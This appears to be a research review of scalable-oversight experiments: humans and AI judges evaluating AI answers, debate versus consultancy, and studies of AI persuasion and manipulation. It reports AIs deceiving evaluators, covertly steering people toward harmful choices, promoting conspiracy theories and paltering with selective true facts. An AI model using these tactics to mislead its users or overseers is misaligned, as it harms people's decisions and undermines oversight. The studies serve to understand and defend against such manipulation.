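In the first experiment, 192 people each answered four questions after chatting with GPT-3.5, taking a median of about seven minutes per question. Half of them first read the AI's arguments for both answers, a minimal form of debate. In the second, 106 freelancers each answered 48 questions over several weeks. For each question, they saw GPT-4's answer and reasoning, then spent about 20 minutes researching on the web. Half also got six suggestions from GPT-4 about what to look up. The freelancers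 could have matched GPT-4's 75% accuracy by accepting all of its answers.

| | With the AI's help only | With extra help | No AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chat, about 7 minutes | 69% | 73% (arguments for both answers) | not tested |
| Web research, about 20 minutes | 74% | 73% (suggestions for research) | 73% (ten people) |

The extra help produced no significant overall improvement in either experiment. In the first experiment, people who had read arguments for both answers did better on the questions that the AI got wrong. Across both groups, people answered 72 of those 192 questions correctly, or 38%. In 20 of those 72 cases, the AI had switched to the right answer during the chat, and in 40 the person had noticed a contradiction or pieced the answer together from the AI's replies. Recchia and colleagues point out that looking for contradictions would stop working against a model that can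 keep a false story consistent.

The second experiment recorded people's confidence before and after their research, so it shows how extra effort changed each person's judgment. On average, research roughly doubled the odds people assigned to the correct answer. But people also became more confident in the AI's answer when it was wrong, which suggests that much of the gain came from growing trust in an AI that was usually right. As in Aslett and colleagues' study of news articles, searching sometimes strengthened a false belief.

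The freelancers' explanations show how this happened. Many looked for something that contradicted the AI, found nothing, and took that as confirmation. One who couldn't settle a legal question wrote, "I had no choice but to lean towards the answer AI provided". Failing to find a contradiction is weak evidence that the AI is right when the searcher doesn't know what a contradiction would look like. The AI's suggestions didn't solve this. Specialists reviewed the suggestions for questions that GPT-4 got wrong and thought only 39% were likely to point a non-expert in a useful direction.

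Paying for correct answers didn't help much either. The first 67 freelancers got a flat fee of $17.50 per question, and among them the group with suggestions did slightly worse than the group without. The remaining 39 could also earn $15 for each correct answer. With this bonus, the difference between the groups disappeared, but accuracy stayed at about 75%. They could research for longer than 20 minutes, but few did.

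The ten people who worked without AI were about as accurate as everyone else, but they probably made different mistakes. If their errors were independent of the AI's, they would have agreed with only 27% of its wrong answers. Real errors overlap more, because some questions are hard for everybody. An evaluator who does the research before seeing the AI's answer might therefore catch more errors in the same 20 minutes than one who starts from the answer. Hiding the answer may not be enough, though, if the evaluator can guess it.

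These experiments tested simple kinds of help on difficult questions, and Recchia and colleagues caution that the bias might be weaker among experts or with stronger methods. The AI's wrong answers were also ordinary mistakes, whereas a model trained to win approval could presumably take more advantage of people's willingness to defer.

### Knowing, searching and overruling

An expert may reject a wrong output because they already know the right answer, or because they know where to find evidence against the wrong one. In either case they must also be willing to overrule the AI. Let k be the chance that the evaluator knows the answer, s the chance that they find the evidence if they don't, and o the chance that they act on what they know or find. The chance that they reject a wrong output is then

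o × [k + (1 − k)s].

For a non-expert with k = 10%, s = 40% and o = 60% (illustrative figures), this is 28%. Doubling s alone raises it to 49%, and raising o to 100% alone raises it to 46%. Doing both raises it to 82%, so a better search helps people more when they are prepared to act on what it finds.

An evaluator's knowledge is hard for a manipulator to get around, but it helps mainly within its own subject. Bowman and colleagues excluded one participant from each task for scoring so well alone, at 84% and 89%. One seemed to be unusually good at trivia and the other at speed-reading, and neither talent would have helped much with the other task. In the study of teaching videos, all 12 experts in teaching accepted a biology lesson that placed DNA replication in the wrong phase of the cell cycle, a mistake the AI judge caught. One expert remarked on lacking the subject knowledge to judge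 the point.

Critiques are meant to show people where to look, a skill that varies widely from person to person. Two of the ten people who researched without AI got 90% and 88% of the questions right, more than any of the 106 freelancers who had seen the AI's answers, while two others got only 50% and 58%. The skill may be hard to pass on. Recchia and colleagues trained a version of GPT-4o on 72 records of how the two best performers had done their research, but it answered new questions no better than GPT-4o did when asked directly.

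Willingness to overrule the AI is the easiest of the three to change, since an organisation can tell its evaluators to reject anything they doubt. But this only makes them stricter, so recall falls too. Critiques that point to a passage the evaluator can check are more useful, because the evaluator can find out whether a doubt is justified before acting on it.

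## Debate experiments with human and AI judges

In a debate, each side is a critic that also defends its own answer. Judges in debate experiments usually do better than judges who hear from a single adviser, and better still when both debaters are stronger. Extra rounds of argument have added little. Much of the benefit seems to come simply from hearing both sides, and judges gain most when the debaters know something the judges don't.

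In the most common design, the debaters read a long story that the judge doesn't read. The questions come from QuALITY, the collection that Bowman and colleagues also used. Each debater defends one of two possible answers, quoting the story where it helps, and the judge picks an answer.

Experiments usually compare debate with consultancy, where a single adviser's answer is wrong half the time. In a debate, one of the two answers is always right and the judge has to choose one, so the judge can't avoid wrong answers by rejecting everything, and the false positive rate is the same as the error rate.

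### From 90 seconds to a full debate

The first results were discouraging. *Single-Turn Debate Does Not Help Humans Answer Hard Reading-Comprehension Questions* (Parrish, Trivedi and colleagues, 2022) tested 194 online workers, who had 90 seconds per question. Everyone could look through the story the question was about. Some also saw short quotations that experienced writers had picked to support each answer, and others saw both the quotations and the writers' arguments. With only the story, people got 63–70% of questions right, depending on how the researchers had chosen the wrong option. Quotations raised this to 72–74%, and adding the arguments lowered it to 68–72%.

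More time didn't obviously help. In pilot rounds, limits of 60, 90 and 120 seconds made almost no difference. In the main experiment, workers shown arguments took a median of 57 seconds to answer, and workers with longer average times were no more accurate. Two minutes is far too short to read the story, so we can't infer from these results what effect ten minutes would have had. Every ten extra words in an argument made workers about 1.2 percentage points more likely to choose its answer, even though arguments for right answers weren't significantly longer than arguments for wrong ones.

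Debaters in that experiment never replied to each other. In a follow-up, *Two-Turn Debate Doesn't Help Humans Answer Hard Reading Comprehension Questions* (Parrish, Trivedi and colleagues, 2022), writers added counter-arguments, and judges had up to five minutes per judgment. The 16 judges were the better-performing half of an initial group of 32. Without arguments, they were right 75% of the time, wrong 17%, and otherwise abstained. With arguments and counter-arguments, they were right 72% of the time and wrong 21%, not a significant difference. A larger penalty for mistakes cut wrong answers to 13–14% with or without arguments, but only because judges abstained more often.

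*Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* (Michael, Mahdi and colleagues, 2023) hid the story from the judge and got a much better result. The 19 participants, most of them from New York University's debate team, served as both debaters and judges. A judge saw only the arguments and short quotations that the software marked as genuine. After each round, the judge could ask questions, then gave a probability for each answer and decided whether to continue. Each extra round slightly lowered the judge's score. Judges were right in 84% of debates and 74% of consultancies.

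The average session was about 1,000 words long, which takes about four minutes to read, and judges also spent time writing. Debates took 2.7 rounds on average and consultancies 4.0, so Michael and colleagues describe debates as 68% as long as consultancies. But each debate round contained more text, and multiplying the averages suggests that debate judges read only about a tenth less expert text than consultancy judges.

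Extra time probably explains little of the difference between these results and the earlier ones. The judges in the two-turn experiment had five minutes per judgment, which may be about as long as Michael and colleagues' judges spent reading. But the later debaters were more skilled, replied to each other over several rounds and answered the judge's questions. The judges also had to meet a different standard. Leaving out abstentions, Parrish and colleagues' five-minute judges were right about 81% of the time with no arguments at all, because they could search the story themselves. That left debate little room to help. Michael and colleagues' judges nearly always started close to 50%, so debate may have done for them roughly what five minutes with the story and some good quotations did for the others. (The questions and judges differed, so this comparison is rough.)

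Some of Michael and colleagues' judges may have stopped too soon. In a quarter of the debates they got wrong, judges had decided after a single round, and in another 8% they had stopped immediately after changing their minds. Michael and colleagues suggest requiring an extra round in such cases. The idea is sensible, but there were only about 25 wrong verdicts, and we would also need to know how often judges who stopped after one round were right.

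### Stronger debaters

Khan, Hughes and colleagues (2024) found in *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* that making both debaters more persuasive helps the honest side more than the dishonest one. They used AI debaters, mainly GPT-4-Turbo, which is now far behind current models. For each argument, the debater wrote up to 32 versions, and a second model picked the one most likely to persuade a judge. Debates had three rounds. Debate and consultancy transcripts had the same 900-word limit, so a higher word limit can't explain a difference in accuracy between them.

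| What the judge gets | Human judges | AI judge |
|---|---|---|
| Question and answers only | 60% | 48% |
| Consultancy | 78% | 54% |
| Debate | 88% | 76% |
| The whole story | about 89% (from earlier research) | 92.5% |

The AI judge's accuracy rose as debaters became more persuasive but fell as consultants did, because selecting arguments by a judge's preferences helped consultants more when they were defending a wrong answer. The same pattern held for judges whose preferences hadn't been used in the selection. Debaters stopped improving when their arguments were selected from more than about 16 versions.

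Michael and colleagues found a similar pattern when they replaced their human debaters with GPT-4, which argued less well. Judges were right in 78% of debates and 80% of consultancies with GPT-4, compared with 84% and 74% with humans. Judges accepted 40% of the wrong answers defended by human consultants but only 13% of those defended by GPT-4. In *Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy*, Arnesen, Rein and Michael (2024) trained models by having them debate copies of themselves, which made judges more accurate.

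Stronger debaters help because the honest side often fails to make its best case. Khan and colleagues read the debates that human judges got wrong and found that the most common cause was a weak argument for the right answer, usually a poorly chosen quotation. Michael and colleagues found that the honest debater had neglected important evidence in 46% of the debates that judges got wrong. This matches the theory's prediction that a careful judge can't make up for an honest debater who misses the other side's error. But both debaters improved together in these experiments, so the results don't show what happens when the dishonest debater is much stronger.

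Much of the AI judge's accuracy also depended on verified quotations. Its accuracy fell when Khan and colleagues removed the quotations from the debate, and rose above that of the full debate when they kept only the quotations. A dishonest debater can use free text to explain away evidence, but can't invent a quotation if the software checks it against the story. Khan and colleagues acknowledge that without such a check, a liar could make up a different story and the judge couldn't tell.

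### Judges with beliefs of their own

Rahman, Issaka and colleagues (2025), in *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*, tested debate on claims about COVID-19 with 68 American judges who already held views about the disease, half of them mainstream and half sceptical. The AI debaters and consultants were all GPT-4o with access to reference sources. Each session took about 11 minutes and had three rounds, in which judges could ask questions.

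| | Before | After debate | Before | After consultancy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All judges | 63.2% | 70.1% | 61.4% | 60.0% |
| Mainstream views | 64.2% | 71.1% | 63.4% | 56.0% |
| Sceptical views | 62.0% | 69.0% | 59.3% | 64.3% |

The difference between debate and consultancy could be chance for sceptical judges, but it was large for mainstream judges. The opposing debater made mainstream judges less likely to be talked out of correct answers. They abandoned only 13% of their correct answers after a debate, compared with 36% after consultancy. They corrected a similar share of their initial mistakes in both settings, about 43% after a debate and 42% after consultancy.

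Consultants often persuaded judges, even when arguing for the wrong answer. Across both groups, judges finally chose the consultant's answer in 84% of the sessions where it was right and 63% of those where it was wrong. Of the judges who started with the right answer and then heard a consultant argue for the wrong one, half switched. Eleven minutes of questioning a single consultant left judges slightly less accurate than they had been on their own.

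In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026), 507 people each took part in one session about an unfamiliar scientific or technological development, such as mirror life (hypothetical organisms built from mirror-image molecules). The debaters were copies of Claude Opus 4.5, each limited to 100 words per round for three rounds. Accuracy rose from 41.3% to 57.6% among people who judged the debated claim on their own, and went from 51.3% to 48.8% among those in consultancy.

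The rise after debate is statistically significant, but it's weaker evidence than that suggests. The percentages correspond to 53 correct answers out of 92 after debate and 39 out of 80 after consultancy, and a gap of that size could easily be chance. The debate group also started below 50%, so even people who switched answers at random would have improved. Carro and colleagues got a firmer result from a larger sample, which added people who had judged a debate before discussing it in a group. After the debate, 61% of the combined sample were right, which is clearly better than guessing, and 74% of those who were at least 75% confident were right.

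Carro and colleagues also tested whether people learned something general from a debate by asking them afterwards about a related claim. Their accuracy was 58.4%, almost the same as for the debated claim but not significantly above chance.

### Two separate advisers

Debate differs from consultancy in that the judge hears a case for each answer and the debaters respond to each other. To find out which difference matters more, researchers use double consultancy, in which two advisers argue for different answers without replying to each other. Arnesen and colleagues found that double consultancy performed nearly as well as debate when the judge was an AI.

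Signal detection theory suggests that the same may be true of people. If a judge forms independent impressions of two arguments, being able to compare them multiplies d′ by √2. Judges of Michael and colleagues' human consultants accepted 40% of wrong answers and, given an overall accuracy of 74%, about 88% of right ones. That gives a d′ of about 1.4. Someone with this ability who compared two separate arguments would be right with probability

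Φ(d′/√2) ≈ 84%,

where Φ(z) is the share of a normal curve that lies below z. The actual accuracy in debates was also 84%. The table repeats the calculation for the other two experiments with human judges.

| Human judges | Consultancy | Predicted for two separate advisers | Debate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Michael and colleagues | 74% | 84% | 84% |
| Rahman and colleagues | 60% | 68% | 70% |
| Khan and colleagues | 78% | at least 86% | 88% |

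These predictions are probably somewhat too high, because a judge's impressions of both arguments depend on the same background knowledge. The exchange between debaters may therefore add more than the table suggests. Still, simply hearing both sides could account for most of debate's advantage over consultancy in all three experiments.

*Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight* (Jiang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) directly compares debate with disagreement resolution, the method it proposes, using small AI judges. The researchers collected 620 expert-level multiple-choice questions on which two models, both more capable than the judges, disagreed and exactly one was right. In debate, the models had to defend their first answers for five turns. In disagreement resolution, they looked for the point on which their disagreement depended and could change their answers.

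| Help for the judge | Average accuracy |
|---|---|
| None | 19.6% |
| Debate | 49.2% |
| Two separate advisers | 57.0% |
| Disagreement resolution | 62.1% |

Debate did badly here. A coin toss between the two models' answers would have been right 50% of the time, so the judges learned nothing useful from five turns of argument except which two answers to consider. Jiang and colleagues write that the interactive methods generally beat two separate advisers, but by their figures debate did so in only four of 12 conditions and disagreement resolution in nine.

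Disagreement resolution doesn't really make the judge harder to fool, because the judge has almost no effect on the outcome. The two models agreed in at least 96% of cases, and one of the judges, GPT-4o-mini, accepted the agreed answer 605 times out of 607. Always believing the stronger model would have given an average accuracy of 64.6%, slightly better than disagreement resolution. Jiang and colleagues assume that the two models are honest, but two dishonest models could get nearly any wrong answer accepted by agreeing on it. The method also lost its advantage with more capable judges, which did about three points better with debate.

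### Judges who can see everything

In the experiments with hidden stories, a debater can settle a question by quoting one sentence that the judge hasn't seen, which is much easier than improving the judge's reasoning. *On Scalable Oversight with Weak LLMs Judging Strong LLMs* (Kenton, Siegel and colleagues, 2024) extended the experiments to mathematics, programming, logic and questions about images. When the judge had the same information as the debaters, debate often did no better than having the judge answer directly. It could reduce accuracy if the judge was much weaker than the debaters, or was the same model.

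Judges who already do well have less to gain from debate. Suppose every judge corrected 43% of their mistakes and abandoned 13% of their correct answers, as Rahman and colleagues' mainstream judges did after debates. A judge who started at 50% accuracy would then rise to 65%, one who started at about 76% would stay there, and one who started at 90% would fall to 82%. Knowledgeable judges are presumably harder to mislead, so the real loss should be smaller. But a debate always includes an argument for the wrong answer, which can only harm a judge who would have been right anyway.

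Debate can still help a judge who sees everything, if the opponent notices things that the judge misses. In *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026), one AI solved programming problems or visual puzzles and explained its solution. A critic, played by the same model, then said whether it agreed and why, and a weaker model judged whether the solution was correct. The consultancy comparison had no critic. No model had to argue against its own assessment of an answer, which makes this version of consultancy fairer than the usual one but also means it involves less deliberate deception.

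The critic helped in three of the five model pairs tested. It raised the judge's score by 14 to 16 points on a measure that gives equal weight to correct and incorrect solutions, though one of these gains shrank to 7 points with a simpler prompt. The judge's false positive rate fell by 7.3 to 10.0 points, and the judge rejected correct solutions about as often as before, so it became better at telling correct solutions from incorrect ones rather than just stricter.

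In the other two pairs, the critic made no difference. Elasky and colleagues identify two reasons: the critic was no better than the judge at recognising wrong solutions, and the judge stopped checking for itself. In one of these pairs, the judge worked through the problem in 67–82% of its correct verdicts without a critic, but in only 16–31% with one. It summarised what the critic had said instead of testing it. In the three successful pairs, judges with a critic checked about as often as without one, or more often.

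This is a serious problem for anyone who adds assistance to an evaluation and expects the evaluator to work as hard as before. But five pairs are too few to separate the two explanations, because the weak critics and the passive judges appeared together. The successful pairs also contained the most capable models.

### More rounds, more text and more questions

If extra argument helped judges as extra checks do in the theory, longer debates should lead to more accurate judgments. The table lists results from the debate experiments that varied the amount of argument, time or judging.

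| What was added | Judges | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Time limit raised from 60 to 120 seconds (Parrish and colleagues) | People | Almost no change |
| Counter-arguments (Parrish and colleagues) | People | 73% right before, 72% after |
| Debate rounds, from one to six (Khan and colleagues) | AI | Best after one or two; weaker judges then get worse |
| Consultancy rounds, from one to six (Khan and colleagues) | AI | Accuracy rises |
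| Questions from the judge during a debate (Khan and colleagues) | People and AI | No change for people, lower accuracy for AI |
| Rebuttals after the opening statements (Elasky and colleagues) | AI | No measurable change |
| Group discussion after a debate (Carro and colleagues) | People | 63% right before, 62% after |
| Three votes by the same judge on a debate (Khan and colleagues) | AI | 4 points higher; further votes add nothing |

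Accuracy in debates mostly levels off very early. In Elasky and colleagues' successful pairs, judges reached the same verdict with and without rebuttals 94–99% of the time. The first statements seem to contain most of the information the judge can use, and both sides then seem to have roughly equal opportunities to persuade. Khan and colleagues suspect that the dishonest side becomes more convincing to AI judges in longer debates.

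In the theory, debaters must narrow the dispute to a single step, but in these experiments they didn't have to, and the judge had to read the whole transcript. The flat results therefore don't contradict the theory, but they suggest that simply letting debaters talk for longer is a poor use of a judge's time. The evidence about people is limited, since the experiment with one to six rounds used only AI judges, and Parrish and colleagues tested just one extra round.

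Consultancy is the exception. Khan and colleagues found that consultants defending wrong answers became less persuasive as the rounds went on, perhaps because asking questions made the AI judge less inclined to agree with them. Pallavi Sudhir and colleagues' small demonstration suggested the opposite. When a lone adviser withholds the decisive evidence, the judge can get it only by asking, which may take several attempts. Michael and colleagues found that in 52% of the human consultancies that ended in a wrong verdict, the judge had failed to get key evidence from a dishonest consultant.

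Longer arguments can also mislead judges. When Khan and colleagues asked debaters for arguments of 100, 200 or 300 words, the AI judge preferred the longer ones, even when they were worse. They therefore imposed strict word limits, without which a dishonest debater could gain an advantage just by writing more.

Adding judges had mixed effects in Carro and colleagues' experiments. Majority votes by small groups of people were right 62.5% of the time after a debate, barely more than the 61% for individuals. Giving more weight to confident people raised this to 65.3%. For AI judges, enlarging a panel from three to seven made no significant difference. Forcing three copies of the same model to agree lowered their accuracy from 49% to 44%, because judges in the minority tended to give in whether or not they were right. But discussion raised accuracy from 58% to 64% in panels of seven judges drawn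 from different models and given different personas.

### AI judges as stand-ins for people

Human judges are slow and expensive, so replacing them with AI judges in these experiments would be useful. AI judges can roughly indicate which method works better, at least when the judge lacks information. They predict poorly how well people would do or which mistakes people would make.

In Khan and colleagues' experiment, both people and AI judges were more accurate with debate than with consultancy. Debate improved accuracy by 22 percentage points for the AI judge but only 10 for people, mainly because people were much better at resisting a lone consultant. The AI judges also had weaknesses that people shared less or not at all. They were overconfident, while people in debates were underconfident. Their verdicts could change when the two answers swapped places, and they sometimes believed quotations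 marked as unverified even when told not to.

After the COVID-19 debates, GPT-4o and human judges were almost equally accurate (69.8% and 70.1%), but they were often wrong about different debates. Rahman and colleagues found that the two gave the same verdict on the same debate only 68% of the time, compared with the 58% expected if their errors had been completely independent. GPT-4o's verdicts were therefore only a weak guide to what a person would decide. Giving GPT-4o the demographic details and beliefs of the human judges raised its accuracy to as much as 78.5%, but its agreement with them was still about 66%.

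The AI judges in Carro and colleagues' study differed from the human judges even in whether debate raised or lowered their accuracy. Most had a good deal of prior knowledge of the topics, so they started out far more accurate than the human judges. Debate raised GPT-5.2's accuracy from 85% to 90%, while Claude Sonnet 4's fell from 85% to 79%, a drop that could be chance. The accuracy of Gemma-3-4B, a much smaller model, fell from 72% to 48%. The researchers tried to make AI judges more like uninformed people by instructing them to hold false beliefs, but also told them to change their minds if the debate was convincing enough. If a model kept its false belief, it's hard to tell whether the debate failed to persuade it or it was just following the first instruction.

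## Persuasion experiments on deliberation, warnings and fact-checking

In a debate experiment, the judge picks a right or a wrong answer. Persuasion experiments usually measure how far a conversation or message changes someone's belief or choice, and a changed belief is an error only if there is a truth to check it against. For example, someone persuaded that chemtrails are real has made a mistake, unlike someone persuaded to support denser housing. Few persuasion experiments vary how hard the listener works. Those that do suggest that a little extra thought helps people reject false headlines, but that searching online can make them more likely to believe false stories.

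### More claims than a listener can check

Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026), in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, analysed 18,978 conversations with 6,923 people. In three of their four experiments, people rated their agreement with a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, discussed it by text with a human or an AI, and rated it again. These discussions lasted a median of 14 minutes. A control group chatted with an AI about a non-political topic.

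Compared with that group, the AI persuaders raised agreement by about 13 points. Random online workers raised it by 4.7 points, professional fundraisers by 6.9, the best performers from a persuasion tournament by 7.2, and elite debaters, including four world champions, by 8.3.

Most of the debaters then came back for about eight hours of coaching. They could practise against the AI and see what it would have written at any point in their earlier conversations. The researchers also tested an AI that had to write as briefly and slowly as the debaters.

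| Persuader | Words per message | Seconds per reply | Factual claims per conversation | Effect compared with unrestricted AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Debaters | 54 | 95 | about 3 | −6.0 points |
| Coached debaters | 59 | 110 | about 5 | −4.1 points |
| Restricted AI | 55 | 92 | about 12 | −4.2 points |
| Unrestricted AI | 294 | under 1 | about 37 | – |

(The debaters' claim counts are estimates, based on a reported increase of 1.6 claims, or 54%, after coaching.)

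The restrictions removed the AI's advantage over the coached debaters. If conversations with the unrestricted AI lasted the usual 14 minutes, listeners encountered a new factual claim every 23 seconds. With the restricted AI, waiting for replies alone came to almost 50 seconds per claim. Resistance may therefore depend on how many claims a listener has to check per minute, and a fast AI can produce more than anyone could check.

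This is only an inference, because the experiment varied the AI's output and not the listener's effort. A shorter case may be weaker however carefully people read it. Fifty seconds is also too little time to look much up, given that Recchia and colleagues' participants spent about 20 minutes researching a single question. The coached debaters were as persuasive with about five claims as the restricted AI was with 12, so the number of claims can't be the whole explanation.

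The follow-up survey doesn't support the inference either. Opinions that people form without much thought tend to fade faster, so if the AI was more persuasive because it left listeners no time to think, its effect should have faded faster than that of human persuaders. Five to ten months later, however, at least as large a share of the AI's effect remained. It had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, while the human persuaders' effect had fallen from 7.3 to 0.4, which is too small to distinguish from zero.

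*Just the Facts* (2026) tested AI conversations meant to reduce belief in conspiracy theories. Telling the AI to be concise roughly halved the number of words and cut the number of claims per conversation from 26 to 18. Belief still fell by 13.8 points, with no detectable loss of persuasiveness. An AI that had to persuade without evidence or reasoned counterarguments was much less effective. Facts clearly matter to persuasion, but moderately reducing their number may not weaken it. Hackenburg and colleagues' experiment made a larger cut, removing about two thirds of the claims.

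Listeners were also very bad at noticing false claims. The share of a persuader's claims that were false barely correlated (0.05) with how strongly listeners felt their partner had lied or made things up. Knowing more about the issue seems to have helped only slightly. The AI's advantage over human persuaders was 7.0 points for people at the 25th percentile of prior knowledge and 5.4 points for those at the 75th.

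### Arguing for and against conspiracy theories

In *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained*, Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026) studied beliefs that are mostly either true or false. They asked 3,996 Americans to name a conspiracy theory they were unsure about and rate their belief in it from 0 to 100. An AI then argued either for or against the theory, and people rated their belief again. An automated fact-check classed about 91% of the theories as false. The AI was allowed to lie except where noted in the table.

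| AI model | Rise in belief when it argued for the theory | Fall in belief when it argued against |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, safeguards removed | 13.6 | 12.1 |
| GPT-4o, standard | 11.9 | 12.9 |
| GPT-4o, told to argue accurately | 4.6 | 11.0 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 23.2 | 17.1 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 16.1 | 25.3 |
| Grok 4 | 20.9 | 18.5 |

Without the accuracy instruction, the last column is higher for only two of the five models, so the truth had no consistent advantage. It did have an advantage in producing large changes. In the first experiment, 16% of people moved at least 40 points when the AI argued against the theory, compared with 7% when it argued in favour. A rise of 13.6 points in average belief doesn't mean that the false positive rate rose by 13.6 points, because many people may have become a little less doubtful without accepting the theory.

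The accuracy instruction weakened the AI's case for conspiracy theories. In about 15% of those conversations, the AI didn't argue for the theory at all, and often argued against it as it brought in accurate facts. When it did argue for the theory, it had only 64% of its usual effect. Without that instruction, a newer model, GPT-5.2, argued against the theory in most of the conversations where it was supposed to promote it, and belief fell by 14 points. These safeguards required no effort from the listener, but they depend on the developer or operator wanting the AI to be truthful.

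Accurate claims can still mislead. Costello and colleagues examined conversations in which standard GPT-4o argued for conspiracy theories. In the quarter with the most accurate claims, belief rose by 11.5 points, almost as much as the average for that condition. The AI could select suggestive facts and leave out the context that made them harmless, a practice known as paltering. A listener who checked every claim in such a conversation would find few false ones, so checking claims one at a time gives limited protection. For more protection, the listener has to ask what is missing or hear from someone who disagrees, as the judge in a debate does.

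Corrections worked well, at least in the short run. After the first experiment, the researchers told people that the AI had misled them and used a second AI conversation to rebut the false claims from the first. Belief fell by 19.2 points, to 5.8 points below where it had started.

Costello and colleagues describe the correction as more than undoing the damage, and people did end up believing their theory less than they had originally. But people who heard only the case against their theory ended up 12.1 points below their starting point. Those who were misled and then corrected remained about six points more inclined to believe, or nearly ten points more with standard GPT-4o. The two kinds of conversation had different aims, so this doesn't prove that the false claims had a lasting effect. The correction also required somebody to know which claims were false, which evaluators usually don't.

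### Choices that serve someone else

Choices are closer to the accept-or-reject decisions that evaluators make. In *Human Decision-making is Susceptible to AI-driven Manipulation*, Sabour, Liu and colleagues (2025) gave 233 people hypothetical problems, each with one good option and three harmful ones. Participants rated the options, discussed them with an AI and rated them again. Some of the AIs tried to help, and others covertly tried to steer people towards a harmful option.

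In emotional problems, such as a conflict with another person, people switched to a harmful option in 42% of cases with a manipulative AI and 13% with a helpful one. In financial problems, the figures were about 60% and 30%. (The paper's abstract and results section give slightly different financial figures.) Giving the manipulative AI a list of established psychological tactics did not significantly change how often people switched.

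Most people didn't realise the AI was manipulating them. In the financial problems, 87% of those who had talked to the basic manipulative AI called it helpful, and only 13% mentioned signs of an ulterior motive. That rose to 29% when the AI was given the tactics, but people who noticed more signs weren't misled significantly less.

In *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations*, Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro (2026) let 2,012 regular readers choose a real e-book from a large catalogue. The researchers had secretly marked a random fifth of the books as sponsored. When a chatbot listed sponsored books first but described them neutrally, 26.8% of people chose one, compared with 61.2% when it actively promoted them.

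A reader may enjoy a sponsored book, so choosing one isn't necessarily an error. People were about as likely to keep their book rather than take a dollar whether or not the chatbot had promoted it. After learning which books the chatbot had promoted, about 5% of the people in the persuasion groups gave up a book they had first decided to keep. The experiment therefore shows how easily a chatbot can influence people's choices without their noticing, but not how often they end up with something worse.

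### What a warning has to say

A warning is an easy way to make people more careful. Since August 2026, the European Union's AI Act has required companies to tell users when they are talking to an AI. *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots* (Rauchfleisch and Jungherr, 2026) tested whether this disclosure reduces persuasion. All 1,500 British participants talked to the same chatbot, which argued for a policy, but saw different notices.

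| Notice | Average shift towards the chatbot's position |
|---|---|
| None | 12.6 points |
| "AI-generated" label | 13.1 points |
| Label, plus the chatbot's aim and instructions | 6.3 points |

The label probably failed because, even without it, at least 98% of people knew they had been talking to an AI. Labels don't seem to help with written messages either. In *Labeling Messages as AI-Generated Does Not Reduce Their Persuasive Effects* (2025), almost everyone believed the label, but it didn't significantly affect how much messages about public policy changed their views.

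The fuller notice seems to have made people work harder. They reported arguing against the chatbot more, wrote slightly more messages (3.4 compared with 3.0 without a notice) and spent longer in the conversation. Because people reported their counterarguing after giving their final opinion, the experiment can't show that it caused the extra resistance. People may also have found the chatbot easier to resist once they knew it was instructed to hide its purpose.

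A much vaguer warning can also work. In *A light-touch AI literacy intervention helps protect against AI political persuasion*, Orchinik and Rand (2026) told people that language models can be "prompted" to persuade and may present information selectively. Across two experiments with 3,208 Americans, warnings cut the chatbot's effect on political attitudes by about 48%. Telling people which side the chatbot would take made no significant difference.

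Neither experiment shows that warned people became better at telling good arguments from bad ones. The results would be the same if they gave half as much weight to everything a chatbot wrote. Orchinik and Rand found no significant fall in people's trust in AI generally, which suggests that the warning didn't make them suspicious of AI in general. Researchers would need to give the same warning before both true and false arguments to find out whether it made people more discriminating.

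Warnings had less effect on people shopping for books. Salvi and colleagues warned one group that the chatbot would promote some books, and labeled each of those books "Sponsored". In that group, 55.5% chose a sponsored book, compared with 61.2% of people who got no warning or labels, a difference that could be due to chance. Even if the difference is real, the warning and labels removed only about a sixth of the effect of active promotion. One possible reason is that people looking for a new book rely on the chatbot for most of what they know about it, while people who argue about politics already have opinions to defend.

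### Practice and the timing of corrections

If people learn to recognise manipulation, the effort they put into earlier judgments might help with later ones. *When Large Language Models are More Persuasive Than Incentivized Humans, and Why* (2025) gives some evidence of this. Over a series of questions, people followed a deceptive AI's advice less and less, but followed a truthful AI's advice as often as before. This suggests they were getting better at recognising bad advice, not just becoming more suspicious. Sabour and colleagues found a weak trend in the other direction, in which people switched to harmful options more often in later emotional problems, though this could be chance.

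Practising with an AI's help may not improve people's judgment when they work without it. *Althea* (2026), a paper about a fact-checking assistant, describes earlier research in which people discussed news with a persuasive AI. Their accuracy improved immediately, but four weeks later they had got worse at spotting false news on their own. Organisations that give evaluators an AI assistant should therefore periodically test them without it.

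The timing of a correction also matters. In *Timing matters when correcting fake news*, people saw corrections before, during or after reading headlines. A week later, those who had seen them during or after reading believed false headlines less than people who had seen no corrections. Corrections shown beforehand had no such effect. All three timings increased belief in true headlines, so people weren't just becoming more sceptical. The contrast with warnings about chatbots suggests that a general reason for caution can work in advance, while specific facts work better once people have seen the claim. However, the chatbot experiments measured different outcomes, and measured them immediately rather than after a week.

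People tend to find claims more believable when they have seen them before. *An initial accuracy focus reduces the effect of prior exposure* found that this effect was smaller for headlines if people had considered whether they were true when first seeing them. An evaluator who skims an output and plans to check it later may therefore find its claims more believable by the time they check them.

### Seven seconds and unlimited time

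Two experiments directly varied how much people could think about a headline. In *Fake news, fast and slow*, Bago, Rand and Pennycook (2020) tested whether people use reasoning to find the truth or to defend their political side. Participants judged whether 16 real and fake headlines were accurate. One group first had seven seconds to judge each headline while remembering a pattern of dots, which made it hard to think about anything else. They then saw the same headline again and could take as long as they liked. A second group judged each headline only once, with no time limit or memory task.

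Thinking again made people less likely to believe false headlines and had almost no effect on their belief in true ones, so they had become better at telling the two apart and not just more skeptical. In the statistical model, the odds of accepting a false headline fell by about a third. Someone who accepted 30% of false headlines at first would accept about 23% after more thought. The improvement was about the same whether or not a headline suited their politics, so reasoning didn't make them more partisan.

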